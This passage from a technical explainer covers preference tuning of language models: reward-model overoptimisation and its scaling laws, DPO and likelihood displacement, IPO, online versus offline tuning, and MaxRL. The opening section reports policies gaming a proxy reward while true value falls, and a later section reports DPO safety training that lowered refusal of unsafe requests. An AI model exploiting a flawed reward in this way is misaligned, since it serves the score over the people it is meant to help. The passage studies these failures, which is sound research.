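| No tuning | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
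| 5 | 0.002 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.71 | 1.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 3.66 | −0.29 |

At first, the score and the true value rise together, but then the score keeps rising while the true value falls sharply. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor predictor of this failure, because annotators would hardly ever have seen the dangerous answer.

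Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this in a setting where the true reward was known. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of human judges and labelled 100,000 comparisons. Smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on these labels. The researchers then optimised against the smaller models, by best-of-N sampling or by reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score. It rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the curves were close to

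best-of-N: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues settled on it using samples of up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

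Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning reached a far higher KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so a safe distance found for one method doesn't carry over to the other.

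More surprisingly, the KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy. It only made training stop sooner, which the developer could have done by hand. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings. The result is consistent with the gum table, where a suitable β limits the damage but does not correct the reward model's mistake.

Random noise in the reward can't fully explain the fall. If the score is the true value plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in the score is a gain in true value, so the true value rises more slowly than the score but never declines. A decline requires worse errors, such as ones concentrated among unusual answers, like the dangerous one above. The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in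 Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the second curve to methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with GPT-4 as the judge.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true rewards of answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence allowed, and p the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. Then no method can improve the average reward by more than

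s × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The best of n draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s lies at most s√(2 log n) above the mean on average. The first limit follows because a divergence of K nats is roughly enough to pick the best of e^K answers. The second follows because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the data contain no information about the rest. Moving more than about log(pM) nats from the reference model therefore brings no further guaranteed gain, and a hundred times as many comparisons extends that distance by only about 4.6 nats. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the second limit by only 37%.

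Their experiments used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and smaller reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. The best gold score achievable with each smaller model grew in line with √(log M). For the smallest model with noiseless labels, this fit had an R² of 0.99, compared with 0.80 for √M. Log M fitted that model almost as well as √(log M), so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. They enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the result may not hold for a developer who collects more comparisons on the same prompts.

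The bound limits the gain but doesn't predict the fall, because the proof assumes that each answer's score is the best possible estimate of its reward given the comparisons. Optimising such a score never hurts on average, but real reward models fall short of that standard. Aouad and colleagues only selected and reweighted existing samples, leaving policy training and human preferences to future work. In both sets of experiments, the gold model scores answers consistently, whereas the InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

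## Direct preference optimisation

The formula for the optimal policy can also be solved for the reward, so a policy and a reference model determine, up to a constant, the reward for which that policy is optimal. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used this to train a language model on comparisons without using a separate reward model or sampling new answers during training.

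### The derivation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the optimum for penalised reward:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log [π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z

Z is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute the last term. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and β log Z is the same for both:

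r(A) − r(B) = β log [π*(A)/π_ref(A)] − β log [π*(B)/π_ref(B)]

The probability that A beats B is σ of this difference. Putting the trainable policy π in place of π* and taking the negative log-likelihood of the recorded verdicts gives the DPO loss:

loss = Σ −log σ(m)

m = β log [π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)]

This is the reward model's loss with β log(π/π_ref) as the score, which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. In the chewing-gum example with β = 1, the optimal policy raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.30 to 0.78 and lowers that of the myth from 0.60 to 0.21. The two log-ratios are 0.95 and −1.05, which differ by 2, as the original reward scores did.

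Rafailov and colleagues accurately describe DPO as a maximum likelihood objective, but the likelihood it maximises is that of the annotators' preferences. The answers are only inputs, as they are for a reward model.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry model can be written this way, up to a constant for each prompt. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO and two-step RLHF have the same optimum even when the Bradley–Terry model describes annotators badly, provided that the best-fitting scores are finite. DPO therefore doesn't avoid the problems of pooling annotators who want different things.

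### The gradient

For one pair, the gradient of the loss is

−β × σ(−m) × [∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)]

The first term in the brackets is the gradient from supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answer, and the second is the corresponding gradient for the rejected answer, with its sign reversed. As in reward model training, the factor σ(−m) weights each pair by the probability given to the opposite verdict. This factor starts at 1/2 for every pair because the policy starts out equal to the reference model. It then rises for pairs the policy gets wrong and falls for those it gets right.

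"Wrong" here means wrong relative to the reference model, so this pair gets no extra weight for the myth starting out twice as probable as the correct answer.

Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without the weighting factor can cause the model to degenerate, probably because nothing then stops training from continually lowering the probability of rejected answers, as with a reversed fine-tuning loss.

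### A lower loss and a less probable answer

Suppose annotators compare only the correct answer with the myth and choose the correct answer. The table shows two policies that training might reach with β = 1. The last column gives the value of the objective that the derivation started from, calculated with the earlier reward scores (0 for the myth, 2 for the correct answer and −1 for the quiz question).

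| Policy | Myth (rejected) | Correct answer (chosen) | Quiz question | DPO loss | Average reward minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Quiz question unchanged | 0.225 | 0.675 | 0.10 | 0.154 | 0.92 |
| Quiz question rises | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.154 | −1.94 |

In the last row, the correct answer is half as probable as before, yet the loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.154. The myth is now one-twelfth as probable, which means the odds of the correct answer over the myth have risen sixfold. The loss depends only on this change in odds, so a lower DPO loss doesn't mean that the model gives good text a higher likelihood.

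The derivation is still correct. A policy that asks another quiz question 80% of the time is the best policy for a reward that scores the quiz question highest, and no comparison in the data contradicts this reward. If an annotator also preferred the correct answer to the quiz question, that pair would add 2.83 to the loss of the last policy. However, annotators can compare only a small fraction of the possible answers.

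The loss also treats the two answers unequally in practice. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that driving the rejected answer's probability towards zero lowers the loss whatever happens to the chosen one. The correct answer starts with a probability of 0.3, so its log-probability can rise by at most 1.20 nats, while the myth's can fall indefinitely.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the problem to the KL penalty. They prove that the same DPO loss follows from a weaker objective, in which the penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. Each answer contributes π log(π/π_ref) to the KL divergence, and this is lowest when π is π_ref/e, or 37% of the reference probability. When the penalty covers all answers, moving probability from one answer to another increases the second answer's contribution. Under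 the weaker penalty, probability can move to answers outside the dataset without adding to the penalty. At every optimum of the weaker objective, both answers in a pair have at most 37% of their reference probability, as long as some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. The result shows that the loss allows this outcome, but doesn't prove that training will reach it.

### Why the chosen answer falls

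If every answer had its own independent score, one training step would never lower the chosen answer's probability. A step of size 1 from the reference model would raise the correct answer's score by 0.5 and lower the myth's by the same amount. The correct answer's probability would rise from 0.30 to 0.52, the myth's would fall from 0.60 to 0.38, and the quiz question's would hardly change.

In a real network, answers share parameters. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall in the chosen answers' probability likelihood displacement, and they explain it through the vectors that turn the network's internal state into token scores. Suppose these vectors are single numbers on a scale of agreement: −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves its internal state towards agreement, because "No" is higher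 on the scale. A move of 1 changes the three scores by −2, −1 and +1. If the probabilities were 0.05, 0.80 and 0.15, they become 0.01, 0.42 and 0.58. The loss at β = 1 falls from 0.693 to 0.313, but "Yes" is now the most likely answer.

Razin and colleagues found this in small experiments on real models. In each prompt, the model had to agree or disagree with a statement in one token. They first fine-tuned the model on the chosen tokens and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs. All the models also moved probability to harmless variants of the chosen word, such as the same word with a space in front.

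| Model | Training pair | Probability of the chosen token | Other words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | None notable |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | None notable |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None notable |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

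The worst cases involve two words with similar meanings. Many training examples or long answers cannot be the cause when there is only one prompt and each answer is one token, although earlier researchers had suggested both.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues add up the internal vectors over all the positions in each answer, giving H_chosen and H_rejected, and calculate

similarity = H_chosen · H_rejected − H_chosen · H_chosen

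They tested this on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The higher a group's similarity score, the further the probability of its chosen answers fell, and in groups with low scores it rose. Pal and colleagues (2024) had suggested that pairs differing by only a few edits cause the fall, but edit distance did not predict it in these tests.

### Training on refusals that reduced refusals

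The most serious result comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. Both already refused most of them. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. A judge model identified which answers were refusals, these were ranked above non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties. Training on these pairs reduced Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates on new unsafe prompts fell by similar amounts.

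For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the model was learning to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never". Razin and colleagues also trained separately on pairs of refusals and on pairs of non-refusals, and the refusal rate fell in both cases.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores solved the problem and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusal rates dropped again above that, so a developer has to throw away most of the data. DPO on pairs from a range of other models, labelled by people, caused no displacement, which suggests that the problem comes partly from sampling both answers from a model that nearly always refuses. Developers often collect preference data this way, especially when they tune a model in several rounds.

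### How much displacement matters in practice

Displacement is often harmless. DPO has made many models better at following instructions, and *AIPO* (2024) reports that a variant of DPO kept improving a model while the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers fell. The effect depends on where the probability goes. A shift to a better-phrased version of the chosen answer does no harm. But according to *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the probability may well go to an answer that was already likely, so a bias left over from supervised fine-tuning can grow during DPO.

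More recent measurements show the same pattern with longer training. In tests on models that process images and text, *ACPO* (2026) found that under DPO the implicit reward of chosen answers rose briefly and then declined to about +2, while that of rejected answers fell to about −25. Almost all of the margin between them therefore came from the falling reward of rejected answers.

Pipano and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, and tracked the probability of every chosen summary over four passes through the data. Of the summaries that became less probable in the first pass, 99.63% became even less probable in each of the next three. Quality also fell, with GPT-4 preferring the DPO model's summaries to the original model's 51.8% of the time after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. This doesn't prove that displacement caused the decline, because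 other kinds of over-training would have developed over the same period.

SquaredPO replaces the KL penalty with one to which an answer contributes least when it keeps its reference probability. The resulting loss looks like DPO with β multiplied by π_ref/π for each answer. When a chosen answer becomes less probable, this multiplier rises and training pushes the answer's probability back up. Chosen summaries still lost probability, but less than with DPO, and only 4.21% of those that fell in the first pass kept falling.

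After four passes, the SquaredPO model had a win rate of 51.0% against the original, so the method prevented the damage but brought little improvement. SquaredPO scored slightly below DPO on general benchmarks, though its settings had not been tuned. Pipano and colleagues prove that their condition on the penalty is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

### Adding a likelihood term

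The most direct repair is to put the likelihood of text back into the loss. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, minimise

DPO loss − α × log π(chosen) / length

where α sets the weight of the new term. In the gum example with α = 1, treating each answer as one token, the policy that mostly asks quiz questions now has a loss of 2.05. That is worse than the reference model's 1.90, and much worse than the 0.55 of the policy that leaves the quiz question unchanged.

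Pang and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They had Llama-2-70B-Chat write 30 solutions to each problem, then paired solutions that reached the correct answer with ones that didn't. The table shows accuracy on new problems after one round of training.

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6 |
| DPO | 61.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3 |
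| Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions only | 65.2 |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1 |

Plain DPO lowered the probability of the chosen solutions, but adding a likelihood term to the loss raised it. Fine-tuning on those solutions beforehand didn't help, so the term must be in the loss during DPO. Training on likelihood alone wasn't enough because it also raised the probability of the wrong solutions, which look much like the right ones. Three more rounds with the combined loss raised accuracy to 81.6%.

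The likelihood term remains in use. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that DPO with this term worked better than plain DPO for training models on their own judgments. In the refusal experiments, Razin and colleagues found that a likelihood term prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less than filtering the data did.

The developer has to choose α, and Pang and colleagues tried four values. The term also has the same weakness as training on demonstrations, because it lowers the probability of equally good answers that nobody sampled. The combined loss no longer has the reweighted reference model as its optimum, which is the optimum DPO was derived to have.

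### Bounding the margin

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found a different fault, which appears even when the data cover every answer. Suppose annotators always prefer the correct answer to the myth. As with a reward model, the best-fitting scores are infinitely far apart, because σ(m) keeps rising as m grows. The optimal policy then gives the myth a probability of zero, however large the developer makes β, the weight of the penalty for leaving the reference model.

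Preference data are often unanimous even though people's preferences rarely are. If 80% of people prefer the correct answer, three annotators will all choose it about half the time. Each answer is usually compared only once, so every observed win rate is 0 or 100%.

Two-step RLHF has the same problem in theory. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in practice developers regularise the reward model, so it never reaches such extreme scores. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise, although stopping training early helps.

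Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the average probability of winning a comparison, minus the same KL penalty. A probability can't exceed 1, so the penalty always counts. The loss for a pair is

(h − 1/(2β))², where h = log [π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − log [π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)]

Training moves h towards a fixed target and pulls it back if it overshoots. This is a squared error instead of a log-likelihood, so IPO gives up maximum likelihood even for the verdicts. For a single pair with β = 1, the best-fitting margins compare as follows:

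| Share of annotators who choose the first answer | DPO margin | IPO margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 88% | 2.0 | 0.38 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 0.50 |
| 100% | Infinite | 0.50 |

The bound limits how far IPO can correct a badly wrong reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO's loss can reach zero while the policy still ranks the two answers the wrong way round. This happens in the gum example, where the correct answer starts at half the myth's probability and a margin of 0.5 multiplies its odds against the myth by only 1.65. If the quiz question stays at 0.10, the perfectly fitted policy gives the myth 0.49 and the correct answer 0.41. A smaller β fixes this pair, but it also lets the policy move further from the reference model on all the others.

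IPO also doesn't prevent displacement. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO controls the ratio between the two answers' probabilities but not how far each one moves from the reference model. A policy that assigns probability 0.11 to the myth, 0.09 to the correct answer and 0.80 to the quiz question has practically the same IPO loss as the one above. Razin and colleagues saw similar displacement when they repeated their one-token experiments with IPO.

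The original evidence for IPO comes from toy problems with two to four possible answers and no language model. Some researchers have since adopted it. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses it for safety training because DPO's implicit reward is unbounded. But *ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) lists IPO among many DPO variants that have shown no consistent advantage over DPO itself. The argument about infinite scores is sound, but it describes where training would eventually lead, and developers usually stop long before that.

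### Maximising a marginal likelihood

Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, try to return to likelihood altogether. A marginal likelihood adds up the probability of an observation over all the unobserved ways it could have come about. Here the policy writes an answer y, and the chance that y leads to the preferred result is proportional to exp(r(y) + β log π_ref(y)). The objective is

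log Σ π(y) exp(r(y) + β log π_ref(y))

Unlike the penalised reward, it has no entropy term to favour variety, so its exact optimum always gives the single answer with the highest r(y) + β log π_ref(y).

Najafi and Fyshe approximate the sum with the two answers in each pair. Let s be log π(y) + r(y) + β log π_ref(y) for each answer. The gradient of the approximate objective is then

σ(s_chosen − s_rejected) ∇log π(chosen) + σ(s_rejected − s_chosen) ∇log π(rejected)

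Both weights are positive, so training raises the probability of both answers, and it raises the chosen one's more if its s is higher. If the two s values differ by 2, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Because the true rewards are unknown, Najafi and Fyshe replace them with a fixed bonus for chosen answers, rescaled within each batch. They also add a second term, log σ(s_chosen − s_rejected), to strengthen the preference.

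The code printed in the paper gives the two terms equal weight, and in that case they largely cancel:

log(exp(s_chosen) + exp(s_rejected)) + log σ(s_chosen − s_rejected) = s_chosen

Training can change only the log π(chosen) term in s_chosen. The gradient is therefore the same as in supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, and it does not depend on β or the rejected answers.

Najafi and Fyshe compared their method with DPO and with SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model, on models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. They report that their method was less sensitive to β, preserved general language ability better, and matched or beat the others on preferences. If the experiments used the printed loss, β had no effect on training, which would explain the lower sensitivity. They credit the results to implicit preference optimisation, but based on the algebra, the method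 appears to be ordinary maximum likelihood on selected text. That approach is simple and stable, but the model learns nothing from the rejected answers. In the mathematics tests by Pang and colleagues, fine-tuning on the chosen solutions alone reached 65.2%, about 8 points less than training with the loss that also used the rejected ones.

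## Whether reinforcement learning adds anything to likelihood fitting

In 2025 Swamy and colleagues observed that the developers of the most capable models almost always used reinforcement learning, although DPO can fit a policy to comparisons without a reward model or new samples. They also noted that several research groups had found online tuning better than offline tuning. These findings puzzled them because a reward model learns only from the recorded comparisons, so it can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do. The policy then writes new answers, but no person judges them. According to the data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, training a reward model first can lose information about preferences but never add any.

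The usual argument for practice over imitation is that learners see their own mistakes and learn to recover from them. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this applies to an ordinary language model, which can add tokens but not delete them.

### Two routes to one policy

They prove that under ideal conditions the two methods produce the same policy. The simplest version of the proof leaves out the reference model, sets β to 1 and adds an entropy term to reward variety. Any policy π gives each answer y a score, log π(y). A developer can fit these scores to comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, which yields a best-fitting policy, π̂.

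Now suppose that the reward model can represent exactly the same score functions. Both fits minimise the same loss over the same functions, so the best reward model is r̂(y) = log π̂(y). The reinforcement learning step then maximises

Σ π(y) r̂(y) − Σ π(y) log π(y) = −Σ π(y) log [π(y)/π̂(y)] = −KL(π‖π̂)

which is highest when π equals π̂. In the chewing-gum example, the scores were 0 for the myth, 2 for the correct answer and −1 for the quiz question. Subtracting 2.17 from each leaves the predicted verdicts unchanged and turns the scores into the logarithms of 0.114, 0.844 and 0.042, which sum to one. The reward model was already a policy in another form, and reinforcement learning only converts it.

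The same holds for DPO and penalised reward with a reference model, provided the network can represent the best-fitting policies. The proofs also assume that every step finds the exact optimum and, for simplicity, that each optimum is unique. They assume nothing about the number or variety of comparisons, so limited data alone can't make the two methods' results differ.

Swamy and colleagues prove a related result for SPIN, a 2024 method that treats each demonstration as the chosen answer and the model's own sample as the rejected one. In a version with a linear loss, the average gradient is identical to that of supervised fine-tuning. The rejected samples contribute Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇Σ π(y), which is zero because probabilities sum to one.

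### A controlled comparison

To find out which assumption fails in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Each model first learned from example summaries. In the offline version, the researchers then used DPO to train the policy directly on about 93,000 human comparisons. In the online version, they used the same comparisons to train a reward model, starting from the same fine-tuned model. The policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the researchers used the best and worst as a new pair for DPO. Both versions used the same loss and settings, so only the training pairs differed.

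GPT-4o judged outputs on 600 test posts and preferred those of the online models. Their lead was a fairly steady 10 to 12 percentage points across runs with different amounts of comparison data. A round of online tuning also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human judgments. It raised that policy's score on the regularised likelihood objective too, so the improvement was not just an artefact of using GPT-4o as the judge.

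The "online" data in this experiment is one large batch sampled from the starting policy, whereas PPO keeps sampling as the policy changes. The experiment therefore tests whether a reward model and new samples help, not whether any particular reinforcement learning algorithm does.

### Rival explanations

The gap may exist because comparisons are more useful when they involve answers the model is likely to write. Tang and colleagues reached this view in 2024 after testing several other explanations. Swamy and colleagues object that the labels on the new answers come from a reward model trained on the old comparisons. With enough computation, a developer could find the best policy for that reward model without sampling.

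New samples could still make the existing information easier to use, much as extra digits make a Sudoku easier even when the puzzle already has only one solution. If so, adding more samples should help more. The researchers added prompts from the demonstration data, which nearly tripled the online training set, but the win rate barely changed. This is evidence against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the original batch may already have provided most of the benefit.

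Another explanation for the gap between online and offline training is that, without broad enough comparisons, DPO can't keep the policy close to the reference model on answers outside the dataset. Song and colleagues proved in 2024 that DPO therefore needs comparisons with broader coverage than online methods do. Likelihood displacement is one example of this failure. Swamy and colleagues accept that the problem contributes to the gap but doubt that it explains all of it, since adding an explicit reverse KL penalty to DPO doesn't fully close the gap, and SimPO works well without a reference model. They also note that their online and offline runs used the same regulariser. That point is weaker than it looks, because the DPO loss directly restrains only the answers in its training pairs, and in the online runs the model wrote those answers itself.

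Public reward models often train on a wider range of comparisons than policies do, which might also give them an advantage. To test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrow dataset of summaries from the fine-tuned model alone, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Online tuning still improved the policy that had been through offline DPO, but when it started from the fine-tuned model, it only matched offline DPO. They find this unsurprising, since the reward model was only relabelling samples from the same model. But the result also gives Tang's view some support, because the usual gap between online and offline tuning disappeared once the offline data consisted of the model's own answers.

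Finally, reward models might be better than policies at judging unfamiliar answers. The researchers compared three judges that started from the same model and trained on the same data: an ordinary reward model, a policy whose log-probabilities served as scores, and the implicit reward of a DPO policy. The reward model did best on held-out comparisons and the implicit reward did worst. The order was the same when each judge picked the best of many new summaries. The reward model is therefore better even on familiar kinds of answers, but it is still unclear why it learns more from the same comparisons.

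### Judging may be simpler than writing

Swamy and colleagues propose that a good judge is often a simpler function than a good writer. In a maze, a judge only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas a policy has to know the right turn at every junction. A language model faces a similar problem. In the version without a reference model, the best policy gives the next token a probability proportional to

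Σ exp(r(y)), over all complete answers y that begin with the text so far and that token

A policy has to account for every way the answer could continue, while a reward model scores the finished answer. The policy is therefore the more complicated function, and DPO has to learn it directly from the comparisons.

Neural networks seem to need less data to learn simple functions than complicated ones, even when they can represent both. A reward model can therefore learn a simple reward function that fits the comparisons well. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple reward functions. Swamy and colleagues prove that, if this search is exact and the relevant functions are in the permitted classes, it finds the maximum likelihood policy within that smaller set. On this account, online tuning still maximizes the likelihood of the preference data, but over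 fewer policies.

Summaries do appear to be easy to judge. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. The researchers then looked for tasks where judging should be about as hard as writing, because the gap should disappear there.

In one test, the model wrote two-word summaries, and GPT-4o supplied the training pairs and verdicts. Summaries this short leave little future text to anticipate, and online tuning improved the win rate by only about one percentage point. Another test replaced GPT-4o's verdicts with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words from a human-written summary appear in the same order in the model's. A perfect judge would need the human summary of every post, and anyone who had those summaries could copy them. Online tuning brought no improvement. An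 extra pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the model had not reached its limit.

Both results fit the hypothesis, but they also fit other explanations. Two-word summaries leave far fewer possible answers for the comparisons to miss, so DPO's coverage problem shrinks too. A reward model that predicts ROUGE-L poorly, for whatever reason, will also produce poor training pairs. The hypothesis also predicts that the gap will vanish with enough comparisons, but these experiments had too few to show this. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against the hypothesis than against its rivals.

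### When a model's own samples help

The information puzzle disappears if a judge evaluates the new samples, because each new verdict adds information. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses this case for a simplified policy. If all comparisons come from a fixed policy, the error after n comparisons shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. If each batch comes from the latest policy, learning can be much faster because better policies produce more informative comparisons.

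Any gain from reinforcement learning depends on the model writing some answers worth learning from. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, notes that online preference tuning exposes ranking mistakes that a fixed dataset misses, but is still limited by what the model produces. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two rounds of DPO on three models. The same program, PairRM, labelled both the fixed answers and the models' own samples. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following.

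| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Fixed | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own samples | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Fixed, then fixed | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Fixed, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then fixed | 36.4 | about 22 | 5.7 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | about 19 | 5.6 |

Llama, already extensively tuned, always gained more from its own samples than from fixed data. Zephyr did best when trained on fixed data first and its own samples afterwards. Phi-2 got worse after one round on its own samples, though its scores were low throughout and the differences were small. Sun and colleagues infer that tuning has an early stage, when the variety of answers matters most, and a later stage, when their quality matters most. This division is partly a redescription of the results, but it offers a useful practical lesson that a weak model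 may need to train on other models' answers before its own become good training material.

### Making correct answers likely

When a program can check each answer, the model's likelihood of answering a given prompt correctly is p, the total probability of all correct answers, including every chain of reasoning that leads to them. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one maximises the average of p over prompts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that maximum likelihood would instead maximise the average of log p. If only one text counted as correct, log p would be the objective of supervised fine-tuning on that text.

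The difference is in how much each prompt counts:

∇log p = (1/p) × ∇p

Maximum likelihood gives a weight of 100 to a prompt that the model gets right 1% of the time, and a weight of 2 to one that it gets right half the time. Raising the probability of a correct answer, p, from 0.01 to 0.02 adds 0.69 to log p, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.02. Ordinary reinforcement learning counts these two improvements equally. A model that answered every prompt correctly would be optimal under both objectives, but the weighting matters because real models have limited capacity and training time.

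A standard series links the two objectives:

log p = −Σₖ (1 − p)ᵏ/k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

The term (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that k samples are all wrong, or one minus pass@k, the chance that at least one of them is right. Taking gradients gives

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. With T terms, the weight on a prompt is [1 − (1 − p)ᵀ]/p, which rises towards 1/p as T grows. GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)).

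| Success rate p | Ordinary RL | GRPO | 16 terms | 128 terms | Full likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 72.4 | 100 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

GRPO gives hard prompts a weight between those given by reinforcement learning and maximum likelihood, but it also gives a large weight to prompts that the model almost always gets right.

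### Dividing by the number of successes

The gradient of log p has a simple interpretation. Since p is the sum of π(y) over correct answers,

∇log p = Σ [π(y)/p] ∇log π(y), over correct answers y

The ratio π(y)/p is the probability of answer y given that the answer is correct. The likelihood gradient is therefore the average fine-tuning gradient over the model's own correct answers. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning follows this same gradient at its first step if every prompt has equal weight.

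Suppose K of the N samples drawn for a prompt are correct. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up ∇log π(y) over the correct samples and divides by N. MaxRL, the method in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, divides the same sum by K. With 16 samples, the ordinary rule gives the correct ones a combined weight of 1/16 if one is correct and 1/2 if eight are. MaxRL gives them a combined weight of 1 in both cases.

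If no sample is correct, MaxRL makes no update. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, and when there is one, the average over successes has an expected value of ∇p/p. Multiplying the two gives

expected update = [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]/p × ∇p

which is exactly the gradient of the first N terms of the series. Extra samples make the ordinary gradient less noisy, but in MaxRL they also bring the objective closer to the likelihood. The practical version subtracts a baseline and skips prompts without a success, so it matches N − 1 terms.

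Reinforcement learning on checked answers thus makes correct answers likely, however they are worded, whereas pre-training makes text from a corpus likely. It also weights prompts differently. MaxRL keeps the first change but largely restores the weighting that likelihood would give. Preference tuning also changes what becomes likely, favoring responses that people approve of, but MaxRL can't be applied directly to a reward model's scores because it requires rewards of 0 or 1.

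### Results against GRPO

The researchers first tested MaxRL on image classification, where they could also maximise the exact likelihood. With enough samples per image, MaxRL closely followed ordinary cross-entropy training on ImageNet. Standard reinforcement learning made almost no progress, because an untrained classifier is rarely right and its few correct guesses had little effect on training.

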